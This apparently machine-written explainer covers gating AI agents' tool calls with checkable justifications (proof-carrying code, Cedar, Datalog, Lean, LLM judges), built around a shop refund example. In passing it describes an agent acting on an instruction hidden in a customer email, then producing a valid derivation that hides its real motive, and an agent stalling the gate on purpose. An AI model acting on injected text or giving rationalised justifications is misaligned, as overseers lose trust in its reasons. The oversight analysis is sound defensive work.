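# Machine-checkable justifications for AI actions: proof languages, fixed rules and verifiers that gate behaviour

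## What a checkable reason for an action is

An AI agent is a system, today usually built around a language model, that proposes actions and carries them out, such as sending an email, changing a database record or refunding a customer. It acts through tools, which are ordinary programs with a name and some inputs. According to Google Cloud's documentation for its agent platform, the agent sends the model a user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool's name and inputs, and the agent runs the tool and returns the result. This repeats until the model has enough information to finish. Each request to run a tool is a tool call. Until it runs, a tool call is only text, and a program between the model and the tool can still stop it.

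Machine-checkable justification uses that gap. With each call, the agent, or a program acting for it, submits a formal record meant to show that fixed rules permit the action. A deterministic program, the verifier, accepts or rejects the record, always giving the same verdict for the same record, rules and facts. The gate is the point in the system where an action runs only if the verifier has accepted its justification. A gate is fail-closed if it refuses whenever evidence is missing, malformed or undecided.

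### A refund and its derivation

Suppose an online shop's support agent can call a refund tool. The shop's one rule for the tool lets the agent refund an amount on an order if five conditions hold: the customer owns the order, the customer is authenticated (for example, has logged in), the customer has confirmed the amount, the order was delivered at most 30 days ago, and all refunds on the order, including the new one, total no more than its price. Order 17 cost 80. The shop has already refunded 30 of that, and the courier delivered the order 18 days ago. Its owner has logged in and now confirms a further refund of 40.

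The five-condition sentence is a rule, and the set of rules in force is the rule base. The rule base is fixed if the agent cannot alter it while acting. "Order 17 cost 80" is a fact, a statement about the particular case that the reasoning takes as given. A derivation joins the two, step by step:

1. The customer owns order 17. (fact)
2. The customer is authenticated. (fact)
3. The customer has confirmed a refund of 40. (fact)
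4. The courier delivered order 17 eighteen days ago. (fact)
5. 18 is at most 30. (arithmetic)
6. Order 17 cost 80, and earlier refunds on it come to 30. (fact)
7. 30 + 40 = 70, which is at most 80. (arithmetic, from 6)
8. The agent may repay 40 on order 17. (refund rule, from 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7)

A list like this, or a tree with the same content, is called a derivation trace. A program cannot reliably check English, so a working system would write the trace in a proof language, a formal language with an exact grammar for rules, facts and steps.

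The verifier checks each line of the trace either by looking the fact up among those the system accepts or by confirming that the named rule yields the line from the lines cited, so nobody has to find the trace convincing. If the customer wants 60 instead, step 7 requires 90 to be at most 80, and the check fails however the request is worded. The agent can repay at most 50 on order 17.

Real checks need more conditions than these. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), a proposed standard for high-risk AI actions, lists ten. Among them, every leaf of the derivation (a line that rests on no other line) must match an input that the system has already recorded and bound to the case. Every inference step must be of a kind the agreed profile allows. The policy versions must match those in force. No required premise, positive or negative, may be missing. Negative premises are easy to overlook.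 If the shop also required that the account have no fraud hold, a trace that left out this premise could still look complete.

### Logs, explanations and second opinions

Most systems that act already keep some record of what they did, and many agents will give a reason when a user asks, but neither the record nor the reason is a derivation. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) points out that an audit message comes after the event, and that an explanation may persuade without giving anyone a way to verify it. For the refund, the log entry might read "40 repaid on order 17, 14:02", which helps an investigator but comes too late to stop the payment. The explanation might read "the customer was within the return period and had a good reason". Even if this is true, it leaves out the earlier refund of 30, and English prose has no rule that would let a program detect the omission.

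Writers on agent security use the word "proof" for quite different things. He and Yu's Justification Proof is a structured record of the proposed change, the context, the policies applied, the risk and the maximum authority to grant. Several evaluators, which may include simulators and human reviewers, then approve or reject it. This record is much better than a log, but others still have to judge it, whereas a derivation in the sense above requires no judgement once the rules and facts are given.

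Among the alternatives to checkable reasons, companies are most likely to buy a second model's opinion. Google's semantic governance policies, in preview in November 2026, let an administrator write rules in plain English. When the agent's model proposes a tool call, a gateway outside the agent intercepts it and sends it, with the rules and the conversation, to a second language model, which returns "allow" or "deny". After a denial, the gateway replaces the call with a refusal and a readable rationale. In one of Google Cloud's examples, a rule forbids automated refunds above $75, so the system blocks the call when a customer asks for a refund on an $89 order.

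The judging model, a large language model (LLM), reads the rule as written each time, without translating it into a formal policy language. In Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*, Deepti Sehrawat, a software engineer at Google, said, "Because verdicts come from an LLM, which is probabilistic, they may vary." She recommended reviewing the verdicts in a dry run before enforcing them, and keeping other controls in place. She also said the model bases its verdicts on the conversation, the agent's instructions and the policies. A company whose rule depends on the date of its earnings release therefore has to write that date into the agent's instructions. The system does not evaluate streamed responses.

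In exchange, the judge can handle rules that nobody knows how to write formally. By default it also compares each call with what the user asked for. If a user asks for a calendar summary and the model, misled by text in some document, proposes to send an email, the check is meant to catch the mismatch, which no five-condition rule covers. The judge is a strange choice for the $75 limit, though. The model very probably compares 89 with 75 correctly nearly every time, but one line of code does so every time, and anyone can read the line. The rationale that comes with a denial is an ordinary explanation, produced by the same process as the verdict, so it doesn't make the judge as reliable or as easy to check as the code.

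### The policy engine and the supplied proof

Google calls its judging component a policy engine, but the term usually means, more narrowly, a deterministic program that works out the verdict itself and receives no proof. The agent sends only the call, "repay 40 on order 17", and the engine fetches the facts, evaluates the five conditions and returns a verdict. Cedar, from Amazon Web Services, is a well-known example. He and Yu note that it comes with tools that turn policies into formulas for an automatic solver, and with machine-checked proofs about the engine itself.

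A policy engine is enough for the refund rule, and a shop with only that rule has little reason to ask its agent for proofs. A policy engine is no longer enough when the verdict is hard to compute. It must decide every request quickly and without help, so its rules can only use conditions that a program can settle on the spot. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), which applies the alternative of asking the agent for proofs to tool calls, makes this argument against policy engines.

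In the alternative, proof-carrying design, the untrusted agent finds a proof and submits it with the call, and the trusted party only checks it. The rules can then be as demanding as needed, provided the agent can find the proofs. If it can't find one, the action does not run, even if the rules permit it and a more capable agent would have found a proof.

### Proof-carrying code

The design comes from operating systems research. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) began with packet filters. A packet filter is a small routine that checks each packet arriving from the network and decides whether an application wants it. It runs fastest inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, but a faulty or hostile routine there can overwrite anything. The standard remedies, interpreting the filter instruction by instruction or adding a check before each dangerous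 memory access, make it slower.

Necula and Lee had the kernel's designer publish a safety policy instead. The filter may read only the packet and a small scratch area, may write only to the scratch area, may jump only forwards, and must not change certain registers (the processor's own storage slots). The filter's author proves that the code obeys the policy and ships the proof with it. The kernel checks the proof once, when it loads the filter, and then runs the filter without further checks.

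A good deal depends on who writes the statement to be proved. In this design the author of the filter does not get to choose it. The kernel computes it from the code, starting at the last instruction and working back. An instruction that loads from an address adds the condition that the address is safe to read. A store adds the condition that the address is safe to write. An addition adds nothing new, but it rewrites the later conditions in terms of the sum. Call the condition that has built up by the time the calculation reaches the first instruction VC₀, and call Pre the things the kernel guarantees at the start, for instance that the packet is at least 64 bytes long. The filter's author then has to prove:

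for all register values and all states of memory, Pre ⇒ VC₀

The proof obligation is the exact statement that must be proved before anything may run. If the untrusted side could choose the statement, it could submit a valid proof of something true but irrelevant.

Necula and Lee wrote four filters, each 8 to 47 machine instructions long. Their theorem prover, which they called a toy, took about 5 to 10 seconds to produce a proof when it needed no human help. Checking a proof took 0.78 to 2.35 milliseconds, thousands of times faster than producing one. The checker was about five pages of C.

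Checking a proof is much faster than finding one because finding it requires a search. The prover must guess which rule to apply, to which lines, and in what order, and must back out when a path leads nowhere. The finished proof contains only the path that worked. Necula and Lee encoded their proofs so that they could be checked by type checking, which compilers use to confirm that each operation receives the kind of input it expects. The checker doesn't have to guess, but it does have to read the whole proof. The longest filter took about three times as long to check as the shortest, so checking is fast only for proofs of reasonable length. The code's author still has to find the proof, and Necula and Lee named the automation of proof generation as one of the most serious obstacles to wide use.

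Tampering doesn't help an attacker get unsafe code accepted. If someone alters the code, the kernel will very likely compute a different obligation, which the old proof won't fit. If someone alters the proof, it will fail or prove something else. If someone alters both and the check still passes, the new code is safe too. In *Proof-Carrying Code*, published the following year, Necula contrasts this with a cryptographic signature, which shows who produced a program, although trusted people also make mistakes or act in bad faith. With a proof attached, the recipient has to trust only that a simple checker is implemented correctly and that its own safety policy is sound. Everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold is called the trusted base, and much of the design's appeal is that its trusted base is small.

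This approach suits AI agents well, but not perfectly. A packet filter runs millions of times after one check. On the network traffic that Necula and Lee recorded, their fourth filter took 1,200 packets, a little over a second, to save as much time over the interpreted version as the check had taken. A tool call typically runs once, so the checking time can't be spread over many runs, though a few milliseconds hardly matter next to the time a language model takes to write the call. The more serious difference is in Pre. The kernel could guarantee the starting conditions because it chose the memory addresses itself. The shop has only the courier's word for the 18 days, because it did not deliver the parcel itself.

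### Compiling a reason into a mask

Both designs so far check a call after the agent has chosen it. A third constrains the choice itself with an action mask, which *VAM* (2026), a study of training language models on chess, defines as the subset of actions currently allowed. In that study, a move outside the mask earns a penalty and ends the attempt. A hard mask instead makes such an action impossible.

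*Minimal Viable Reflective Agent* (McFadzean, 2026), a self-described proof of concept that lists ChatGPT 5.2 as second author, uses a formal justification to produce a hard mask on an agent's actions. The steps run in a fixed order: justify, compile, mask, select, execute. One component writes the justification, and a deterministic compiler turns it into a mask. The compiler checks only the justification's form and does not repair errors. If the justification does not compile, the agent takes no action. Otherwise, a separate selector picks from the actions the mask allows. The selector has access to the mask but not to the justification, so an eloquent argument cannot influence its choice.

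For order 17, a justification citing the price limit and the 30 already repaid would compile into a mask that removes every refund above 50. The selector would then choose among the remaining refunds and other available actions, such as declining or asking a colleague. This design needs a set of possible actions that a program can filter. McFadzean's test environment had ten possible actions, and a refund amount with an upper limit is still manageable, but it is hard to see what the set would be for an agent that writes free-form emails.

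McFadzean's aim in *Constructing Reflective Sovereign Agency* (2026) also differs from that of a policy engine. He wants a system whose justifications cause its later choices, so that removing them changes what it does. His experiments remove and scramble the justifications to test whether they cause those choices, which is a separate question from whether the resulting actions are allowed.

### Three questions to keep apart

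A verifier checks whether the conclusion follows from the rules and facts. Repaying 40 on order 17 follows from them, but repaying 60 does not. If the verifier is correct, its answer is as reliable as any in engineering.

Checking the steps of a derivation cannot show whether its rules and facts are right. If the courier's record is wrong and delivery took place 45 days ago, every line of the trace still passes, and the shop pays a refund it never meant to allow. The rule could also be wrong, for example if its writer compared each refund with the price when the shop meant the total refunded. The agent could then refund a further 80 on order 17, making 110 on an order that cost 80, with a valid derivation for every payment. Ciliberto and colleagues concede that enforcing their contracts likewise cannot repair an agreement that gets the parties' intentions wrong.

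A derivation that the verifier accepts may not give the reason the agent acted. The agent might decide on the refund because of an instruction hidden in a customer's email, and only then put together the eight steps. Every step is true, and the verifier accepts. The shop has lost nothing on this payment, because its rules allowed the refund whatever the motive, and Ciliberto and colleagues are right that a gate can work without detecting self-interest or manipulation. But an accepted derivation is not evidence of how the agent makes decisions, or that it will take the same care where there is no gate.

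## Choosing the proof language

Almost any proof language could express the eight steps for order 17. The choice matters once the shop wants more complicated rules, because it determines how hard the gate's job can become. A policy engine receives only the call, so it has to settle provability, which is whether any proof of a statement exists. A verifier that receives a proof only has to do proof checking, which is deciding whether that text is a correct proof of the statement.

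A question is decidable if some program always halts with the right yes-or-no answer. In the weaker proof languages, whether a statement is provable is decidable, and often quickly. In more expressive languages it is still decidable but can take impractically long, and in the most expressive it is undecidable. Checking a given proof is decidable in almost all of these languages, including many where provability is not.

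Complexity theorists sort decidable questions by how the time or memory needed to answer them grows with the size of the input. A question is in P if the time grows no faster than some fixed power of that size (polynomial time). It is in NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time, and in coNP if every "no" has one. PSPACE is the class of questions that can be answered with polynomial memory. EXPTIME and NEXPTIME are the versions of P and NP that allow exponential time. A question is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other question in it.

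| Language | What a shop can state in it | What it can't state | Deciding a verdict without help | Checking a supplied proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional Horn rules: if–then rules without variables | "If these five statements hold, refund 40 on order 17" | One rule for all orders | Linear time | Linear in the proof's length; proofs are short |
| Datalog: if–then rules with variables | One refund rule for every order; chains of delegated authority | "Unless there is a fraud hold"; sums | Polynomial in the facts; EXPTIME-complete if the rules vary too | Fast per step; proofs can be exponentially long if the rules vary |
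| Datalog with stratified negation | The same, with "unless there is a fraud hold" | Sums; rules that negate each other in a circle | As for Datalog | Must also cover what is absent, which costs nearly as much as deciding |
| Quantifier-free linear arithmetic: sums, comparisons, "and", "or", "not" | The 30-day and price limits, even with some amounts uncertain | Products of two unknown amounts; one rule for all orders | Simple arithmetic if every number is known; otherwise coNP-complete | Fast per step; proofs can be exponentially long |
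| Bernays–Schönfinkel class: "there are … such that for all …", no functions | "Nobody approves a refund they proposed" | "Every approver has a supervisor"; sums | Decidable; testing consistency is NEXPTIME-complete | Fast per step; some proofs exceed any polynomial length |
| Temporal logic over finite histories: "before", "since" | "The customer confirmed after the last change of amount" | Sums over the history | Linear in the history for a fixed rule; PSPACE-complete over all histories | For one history, no easier than replaying it |
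| First-order logic: "for all" and "there is" in any order | "Every approver has a supervisor" | "Every chain of delegation is finite" | Undecidable | Fast per step; no computable limit on length |
| Higher-order logic and Lean's type theory | "No sequence of refunds, however long, exceeds the price" | Whatever nobody has defined, such as "a good reason" | Undecidable | Usually fast; Lean needs a resource limit |

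The order of proof languages from weak to strong is only rough. For instance, Datalog can follow a chain of delegation of any length, which first-order logic can't define.

### Rules with variables

For propositional rules, the procedure starts with the accepted facts. In each round, it adds the conclusion of every rule whose conditions are all present, and it stops when a round adds nothing. Dantsin, Eiter and colleagues note in their survey, *Complexity and Expressive Power of Logic Programming*, that the number of rounds is at most one more than the number of rules, and that with a suitable data structure the whole computation takes linear time. But with propositional rules, the shop would need a separate rule for every order and amount.

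Datalog, a language from database research, adds variables. The refund rule becomes:

```
may_refund(Order, Amount) ←
    owns(Customer, Order), authenticated(Customer),
    confirmed(Customer, Order, Amount),
    in_time(Order), within_price(Order, Amount)
```

The arrow means "if", the commas mean "and", and the capitalised names are variables. Plain Datalog can't add or compare numbers, so another program has to supply `in_time` and `within_price` as facts. What Datalog handles well is recursion, where a rule uses its own conclusion as a condition:

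```
authorised(X) ← head_of_support(X)
authorised(Y) ← authorised(X), delegates(X, Y)
```

These two rules follow a chain of delegation from the head of support through any number of people.

A program can decide a Datalog verdict by replacing the variables with names in every possible way and then running the propositional procedure. A rule with *v* variables has *nᵛ* instances when there are *n* names. With 100 names, the refund rule's three variables give a million instances, and a rule with six variables gives a trillion. Krötzsch (2015) notes in *Foundations of Databases and Query Languages* that the set of instances is polynomial in the size of the data but exponential in the rules. If the rule base is fixed, so is *v*, and the work grows as a fixed power of the number of facts, but if the rules can vary as well, so can *v*, and deciding the verdict is EXPTIME-complete. Practical engines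 avoid writing out most instances, but the worst-case complexity stays the same.

A shop that reviews its rules once a quarter and receives new orders every minute can rely on the polynomial bound. The exponential bound matters when outsiders submit their own rules with their requests, as in some systems of signed credentials.

Datalog always reaches an answer because it has no function symbols, which build new names out of old ones. Suppose the shop adds a rule that every request R may have an appeal, written `appeal(R)`, and that an appeal is itself a request. One request now yields `appeal(R)`, `appeal(appeal(R))` and so on, and the rounds never stop. With function symbols, no program can decide what follows from every possible set of rules. Dantsin and colleagues show that a few rules can define addition and multiplication, starting from 0 and a function for "the next number". A program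 that could decide what follows from any such rules could therefore also decide whether any polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, and Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no program can do this for all such equations.

Without function symbols, the rules can only derive facts about names that already appear in the rules or the starting facts. If there are 1,000 names, a relation among three of them has at most a billion possible facts. Every round of applying the rules except the last adds at least one new fact, so the process has to end.

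It may take a long time to end, though, and a proof may be long. For example, a set of rules can count in binary, with one rule for each digit. With three digits, the rules lead from 000 to 001, 010 and so on up to 111, in seven steps. With 30 digits, the only derivation of the last number has 1,073,741,823 steps, and the verifier has to read all of them, even though each is trivial to check.

### Rules with "unless"

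The shop will want to refuse refunds to accounts with a fraud hold. A Datalog rule can include "not `hold(Customer)`" if everyone agrees that "not" means the rules and facts give no way to derive the hold. The rules and facts have to determine which holds exist before the refund rule can use the absence of one.

Stratified negation enforces this order. The rule writer assigns each relation a level, which must be at least as high as that of any relation its rules require and higher than that of any relation they negate. For example, holds could be at level 0 and refunds at level 1. The engine completes level 0, treats whatever it hasn't derived there as false, and moves up. *On relating CTL to Datalog* confirms that the complexity remains that of plain Datalog and adds that the rival definitions of negation all agree on stratified rules.

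They stop agreeing when the levels can't be assigned. Suppose one rule permits the refund unless the case goes to a manager, and another sends the case to a manager unless the refund is permitted. Two outcomes are consistent with these rules, which give no reason to prefer either. The refund is permitted and the case doesn't go to a manager, or the case goes to a manager and the refund isn't permitted. An agent that wants the refund could cite the first outcome, and a colleague who doesn't could cite the second.

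Logicians have proposed ways to handle such cases. Under the stable-model definition, both outcomes count, and deciding whether a variable-free rule base has any stable outcome is NP-complete. Under the well-founded definition, both statements come out as "unknown", which a fail-closed gate could treat as a refusal, and the computation stays polynomial in the data. *Extended Magic for Negation* (2019) warns that no meaning for unstratified negation is universally accepted and advises avoiding such negation wherever possible. That advice seems right for a gate, because a company should not have to explain a refused refund by its choice of logical definition. Written policies do contain exceptions to exceptions, which defeasible deontic logic handles in a more orderly way.

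Negation also changes what a supplied proof must contain, because no list of rule applications ends in "there is no hold". For plain rules about holds, the agent can instead submit a set of facts that includes all the accepted ones, contains no hold on this account, and is closed, meaning that applying the rules to facts in the set never produces a fact outside it. Any such set contains every derivable fact, so a hold missing from it can't be derivable. But to confirm that the set is closed, the verifier has to try every rule against it, which is close to deciding the question itself, so the shop gains little by asking for a proof here.

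### Sums and histories

Two of the shop's five conditions are about numbers. When every number is known, the gate can check them by calculation. A logic of arithmetic becomes useful when some numbers are uncertain. Suppose an earlier refund on order 17 went out in a foreign currency and hasn't settled, so the ledger shows only that the total already repaid, *r*, is between 30 and 35. The shop needs *r* + 40 ≤ 80 for every possible *r*. Adding 40 to both sides of *r* ≤ 35 gives *r* + 40 ≤ 75, so the condition holds.

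If a consistent set of linear inequalities over the real numbers, joined only by "and", implies another linear inequality, the proof can always be a list of multipliers. Farkas's lemma guarantees that multiplying the original inequalities by suitable non-negative numbers and adding the results gives the implied inequality or a stronger one. The verifier only has to multiply and add. Allowing "or" makes the problem harder, because twenty independent two-way choices can produce over a million cases. Restricting amounts to whole pennies also makes it harder. If rules can multiply one unknown whole number by another, Matiyasevich's theorem implies that no general decision procedure exists. This is why many policy languages allow only linear arithmetic.

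Other conditions concern the order of events. The shop may require that the customer confirmed the amount after the agent last changed it. Temporal logic can express such conditions with operators such as "since" and "previously". A gate can evaluate a rule about the past as the log grows by storing which parts of the rule currently hold, so the work per event depends on the rule and not on the length of the log. Checking whether two rules agree on every possible history is much harder.

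Designers can often do without a separate temporal language by recording the history among the facts. Ciliberto and colleagues do this, and describe another system, FORGE, which applies Datalog rules to the record of an agent's past actions. Datalog is well suited to this use. Dantsin and colleagues report that one fragment of it, which can be evaluated in time linear in the size of the data, is more expressive than CTL, a temporal logic commonly used in automatic verification.

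### Where deciding becomes impossible

Some rules need "for all" and "there is" together. In 1928 Paul Bernays and Moses Schönfinkel studied statements in which every "there is" comes before every "for all" and no function symbols appear. "Nobody approves a refund they proposed" has this form. So does the question of whether the whole rule base would let one person both propose and approve a refund in any situation. If the statements name twelve employees and assert that one more person exists, then they are consistent only if they hold in some world of at most 13 individuals. A program can search those worlds to check consistency. Their number grows too fast for exhaustive search to be practical in general, but solvers handle many such problems well.

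Adding "every approver has a supervisor, who is also an approver" puts "there is" after "for all", which has the same effect as a function symbol. Each approver leads to a supervisor, then to the supervisor's supervisor, and so on. The chain might loop back on itself, but it doesn't have to.

Without this restriction, the language is full first-order logic, and in 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed that provability in it is undecidable. Turing first proved that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether it will ever print a given symbol. He then wrote, for each machine, a first-order statement that is provable if and only if the machine prints the symbol. A program that decided provability would therefore also decide whether any given machine prints the symbol, which Turing had proved impossible. Dantsin and colleagues recount that later authors found if-then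 rules with function symbols are enough for this construction.

A program can find a proof of any provable first-order statement by checking all possible texts in order of length. But no program can compute, for every statement, a length at which it's safe to stop searching and answer "no", because that would make first-order provability decidable, and it is undecidable. A gate that accepts first-order proofs therefore has to set its own limit on how much it will read.

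### Lean and the cost of checking

Higher-order logic also allows statements about all properties and all rules. Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, is built on a type theory of comparable strength. In either, the shop can state that no sequence of refunds, however long, brings the total refunded above the price. The proof is by induction. The total starts at zero, and the rule allows a refund only if the new total stays within the price.

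A proof in Lean is an expression whose type is the statement it proves. Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks that the expression has that type. This often requires determining that two expressions compute to the same result, as 30 + 40 and 70 do. Logicians call this relation definitional equality, and it lets an agent prove step 7 of the refund by calculation.

Definitional equality in Lean's full theory is undecidable, so no implementation can settle every case, though this rarely comes up in ordinary proofs. A more practical danger is that a one-line proof can require a calculation that would take centuries. The billion-step derivation was visibly long, but the length of a proof like this doesn't show how long it will take to check. The gate therefore needs a limit on time and memory, and it must refuse any proof that exceeds the limit, including the occasional correct one. Otherwise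 an agent could stall the gate, by accident or on purpose.

A certificate can pass Lean's type checker without being fully proved, because Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing proof or declare new axioms. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) accepts a certificate only if the kernel type-checks it and an audit of everything it depends on finds no `sorry` and no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones and a declared list of assumptions. Each assumption on that list belongs to the trusted base. Koomullil's collection of 22 certificate types takes about ten seconds to build on ordinary hardware, with Lean's mathematical library already compiled. The whole collection is built only once, so the build time is a poor guide to the delay per action.

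### Proof-carrying authorization

Designers of access-control systems faced this choice long before AI agents existed. The designers of Taos, a distributed operating system, developed an expressive logic for deciding who is making a request and what they may do, but implemented only a decidable part of it so that the server could decide each request by itself. *Proof-Carrying Authentication* (Appel and Felten, 1999) instead keeps an undecidable higher-order logic and requires the client to supply the proof. This approach later became known as proof-carrying authorization.

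In their example, Alice asks Bob's file server for permission to read a file called foo. Bob starts with three assumptions: Charlie is trustworthy about who owns which cryptographic key, a certain key is Charlie's, and Alice controls the reading of foo. Alice sends two signed statements, her own request and Charlie's certificate for her key, together with a proof that runs roughly as follows:

1. Charlie's key signed the certificate, so Charlie states that this key is Alice's.
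2. Charlie is trustworthy about keys, so the key is Alice's.
3. The key signed the request, so Alice asks to read foo.
4. Alice controls the reading of foo, so she may read it.

Bob's server would not need higher-order logic for these four steps, but Appel and Felten wanted it because "controls" and "is the key of" are not built in and have to be defined. They represent each person as a predicate that is true of the statements that person admits. "Alice controls S" then abbreviates "if Alice admits S, then S". Since the logic can quantify over predicates, anyone can define a notion like this and prove once, from the basic rules, how it behaves. In earlier systems, every new notion needed new inference rules, and the server had to trust each of them. Here the server has to implement only the basic logic, and the client can include the definitions and the proofs of their properties with the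 request.

This would suit a shop that sells goods for many independent sellers. One seller may let any two clerks approve a large refund, while another requires a manager who is on duty that day. The shop's gate could accept approvals from both without having either scheme built in, as long as the shop's own policy gives each seller control over its refunds. *A General and Flexible Access-Control System for the Web*, by Bauer, Schneider and Felten, describes a system built on this principle. The system finds and uses pieces of policy scattered across different machines, and can hide parts of the policy from unauthorised clients.

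Appel and Felten acknowledge that a simple decidable logic makes it easier to prove that Alice cannot reach some other file. In their logic, Bob can check any proof he receives, but he has no general method for determining which proofs he could ever receive. They reduce the problem for clients, who can build their proofs within a decidable part of the logic, chosen for the application.

### Binder, SecPAL and Cedar

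Later designers mostly wanted the server to decide. Binder, which John DeTreville published in 2002, extends Datalog with "says", so that a rule can depend on a statement signed by someone else. SecPAL, which Moritz Becker, Cédric Fournet and Andrew Gordon introduced in 2007, has an English-like syntax and supports delegation and constraints on things such as dates. It restricts how policies can be written, which guarantees that evaluation ends, and translates them into Datalog with constraints. Either language could express Alice's request, but neither lets a client introduce a new notion of control and prove its properties to the server.

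Staying close to Datalog makes individual verdicts quick to compute, but no general algorithm exists for some questions about the rules themselves. For example, after an employee tidies up a shop's refund policy, the manager wants to know whether the old and new versions allow exactly the same refunds for every possible set of orders and accounts. Dantsin and colleagues report that this question is undecidable for Datalog in general, but decidable if at least one of the two versions has no recursion.

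Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, most of them at Amazon Web Services, restricted their language with this second kind of question in mind. The shop's rule fits it easily:

```
permit(principal, action == Action::"Refund", resource)
when {
  resource.owner == context.customer &&
  context.authenticated &&
  context.confirmedAmount == context.amount &&
  resource.daysSinceDelivery <= 30 &&
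  resource.refunded + context.amount <= resource.price
};
```

As described in the 2024 paper, Cedar has no general loops and multiplies integers only by constants. It can't add up a list of earlier refunds, so the shop's application has to supply the total as `resource.refunded`. Chains of membership are also worked out before the policy runs. A policy can check whether an employee belongs to a team, directly or through other teams, because the data passed to Cedar already lists each employee's teams and the teams above them. "Unless" is simple too, because a request passes if at least one `permit` policy applies and no `forbid` policy does. A policy can't refer to another policy's verdict, so policies can't depend on each other in a circle.

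Cedar's compiler can turn any policy that passes the type checker into a formula for an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a mix of logical and arithmetic conditions. The translation is sound and complete, so the solver's answers are true of the policies. It also stays within a decidable logic, so an algorithm can always reach an answer. To compare two versions of a policy, the compiler produces a formula that is true for any request that one version allows and the other refuses. In the Cedar paper's example, an edit meant to stop interns from creating task lists also stopped them from viewing lists they owned, and the analysis produced a specific intern and request that showed the problem. The test questions took 75.1 milliseconds on average to translate and solve.

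This analysis should catch the mistake in the refund rule of comparing each refund, instead of the total, with the price. The solver would return an example such as a second refund of 80 on an order that cost 80. The solver couldn't determine which version the shop meant, but a manager who sees the example will know. AWS also publishes open-source tools that use the same translation to look for inconsistent and redundant policies.

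Cutler and colleagues also found Cedar 28.7 to 35.2 times faster than OpenFGA, a language for permissions based on relationships, and 42.8 to 80.8 times faster than Rego, a popular language based on Datalog. These are Cedar's designers' own measurements on three example applications. A large part of the difference may come from the implementations, so the results don't show that Datalog is inherently slow.

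### How much a policy engine can enforce

Ciliberto and colleagues object that a policy engine "can enforce only rules simple enough to decide on the spot". In one sense this is true by definition, because an engine that computes exact verdicts needs a procedure that always reaches one. They also prove a precise version. A gate is safe if it admits only calls that are certain to keep the contract. If it is undecidable which calls those are, every safe gate that computes its own verdicts must refuse some of them, because a safe gate that refused none would be a decision procedure for an undecidable question.

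Ciliberto and colleagues' illustration is less convincing. A family's agent may spend at most 2,000 euros on a three-night trip. A policy that caps each night at 600 keeps to the budget, but it also refuses a first night at 900 followed by two at 500, a total of only 1,900. A sensible policy author would limit the total instead, with the rule "the amount already committed plus this booking is at most 2,000". This rule allows the expensive first night, and any policy engine that can add can enforce it. Ciliberto and colleagues do say that an engine can enforce the exact rule when it is decidable and someone has worked it out, which is easy in this case. Rules that are "simple enough to decide" can also include delegation chains of any length, exceptions, linear arithmetic and conditions on the history.

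The theorem also needs some care, because an engine doesn't have to decide every case exactly. It could run a theorem prover for two seconds and refuse the call if it finds no proof. This gate would be safe for undecidable rules, though it would refuse some safe calls. A gate that checks supplied proofs also refuses some safe calls, and for sufficiently rich contracts some safe calls have no proof in the chosen logic. The difference is that when the agent supplies the proof, it can spend an hour on a difficult case or use a specialist prover without adding to the trusted base. If the engine does the search, the solver joins the trusted base unless it also produces proofs for a separate checker.

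A policy engine using a language like Cedar, or stratified Datalog with arithmetic, can decide the refund policy at once, without a proof from the agent. Its refusals are also more informative, because they mean that the rules and facts don't permit the action, whereas a proof checker's refusal may only mean that the agent failed to prove that a permitted action was allowed. An engine is the better choice whenever the exact rule can be decided with an acceptable amount of computation, especially when people need to ask questions about the policy as a whole.

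Supplied proofs are worth the effort in two situations. The first is when the evidence and definitions belong to many parties, as with the independent sellers, and the requester is best placed to combine them. The second is when the action is too complicated for a fixed procedure to judge. If the agent wants to run a program it has just written on the customer database, the gate may need proof that the program never deletes an order on any input. Rice's theorem rules out a general procedure for such questions, but the agent can write the program so that the proof is manageable, much as programmers did with packet filters.

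A strong language can also be used before any action takes place. Cutler and colleagues used Lean to prove general properties of Cedar's design, for example that a request fails if no policy permits it. The shop could likewise prove once, by induction, that no sequence of refunds permitted by its rule exceeds the price. To enforce this limit, the gate would then need only one addition and one comparison per refund.

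## Writing the rule base

A shop that wants a gate starts with a returns page and a staff handbook, and someone has to turn the sentences in them into rules the gate can check.

### Choosing the clauses and defining the words

The rule writer first picks out the clauses that a program can check against a tool call. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) does this for the policies of three agent benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) covering customer service, in-car assistants and medical records. The customer-service policy had 120 sentences, but many only gave information or asked for things outside the agent's control. Of the 51 requirements that remained, the researchers judged that ordinary program code could enforce 42. They judged the same of 17 of the 18 requirements for the in-car assistant and 34 of the 57 for medical records, or 74% overall.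 Only five of the 93 enforceable requirements needed complicated checks. Most needed a check of the call's inputs, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. These proportions are a rough guide, because they rest on the researchers' judgement and language models wrote the clinical policy.

The other 33 requirements concerned tone, invented information, the order of a conversation or common sense. A shop's handbook contains many such rules ("apologise warmly", "never guess a delivery date"), and a gate on the refund tool can't check them.

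Many agents have no written policy to start from. Of the 80 security and safety benchmarks that Hong and colleagues reviewed, 49 gave the agent no policy, and 19 gave only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". The researchers considered inferring the rules from the expected answers, but those answers often conflicted. In one benchmark for sales agents, one task counts asking whether a sales lead is qualified as a privacy violation, while the expected response in another is to answer almost the same question. A shop that tries to infer its rules from past refunds may well find that its staff's decisions were just as inconsistent.

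Next, the rule writer ties the words in each clause to data. "Delivered at most 30 days ago" needs a definition of delivery (the courier's scan or the customer's signature), a time zone, and a decision about whether day 30 counts. For each term, the rule writer should record the type, the unit, the system that supplies the value, and what happens when the value is missing.

Constitutive norms define one thing as an instance of another, as in "a courier's scan counts as delivery". Regulative norms oblige, forbid or permit actions. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, uses a traffic rule to illustrate how the two kinds depend on each other. A driver must not proceed at a red light, but may turn right if it is safe. People see at once that this is an exception, but a program needs a rule that turning right counts as proceeding and another that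 defines "safe", for example by counting movement within a metre of another object as unsafe.

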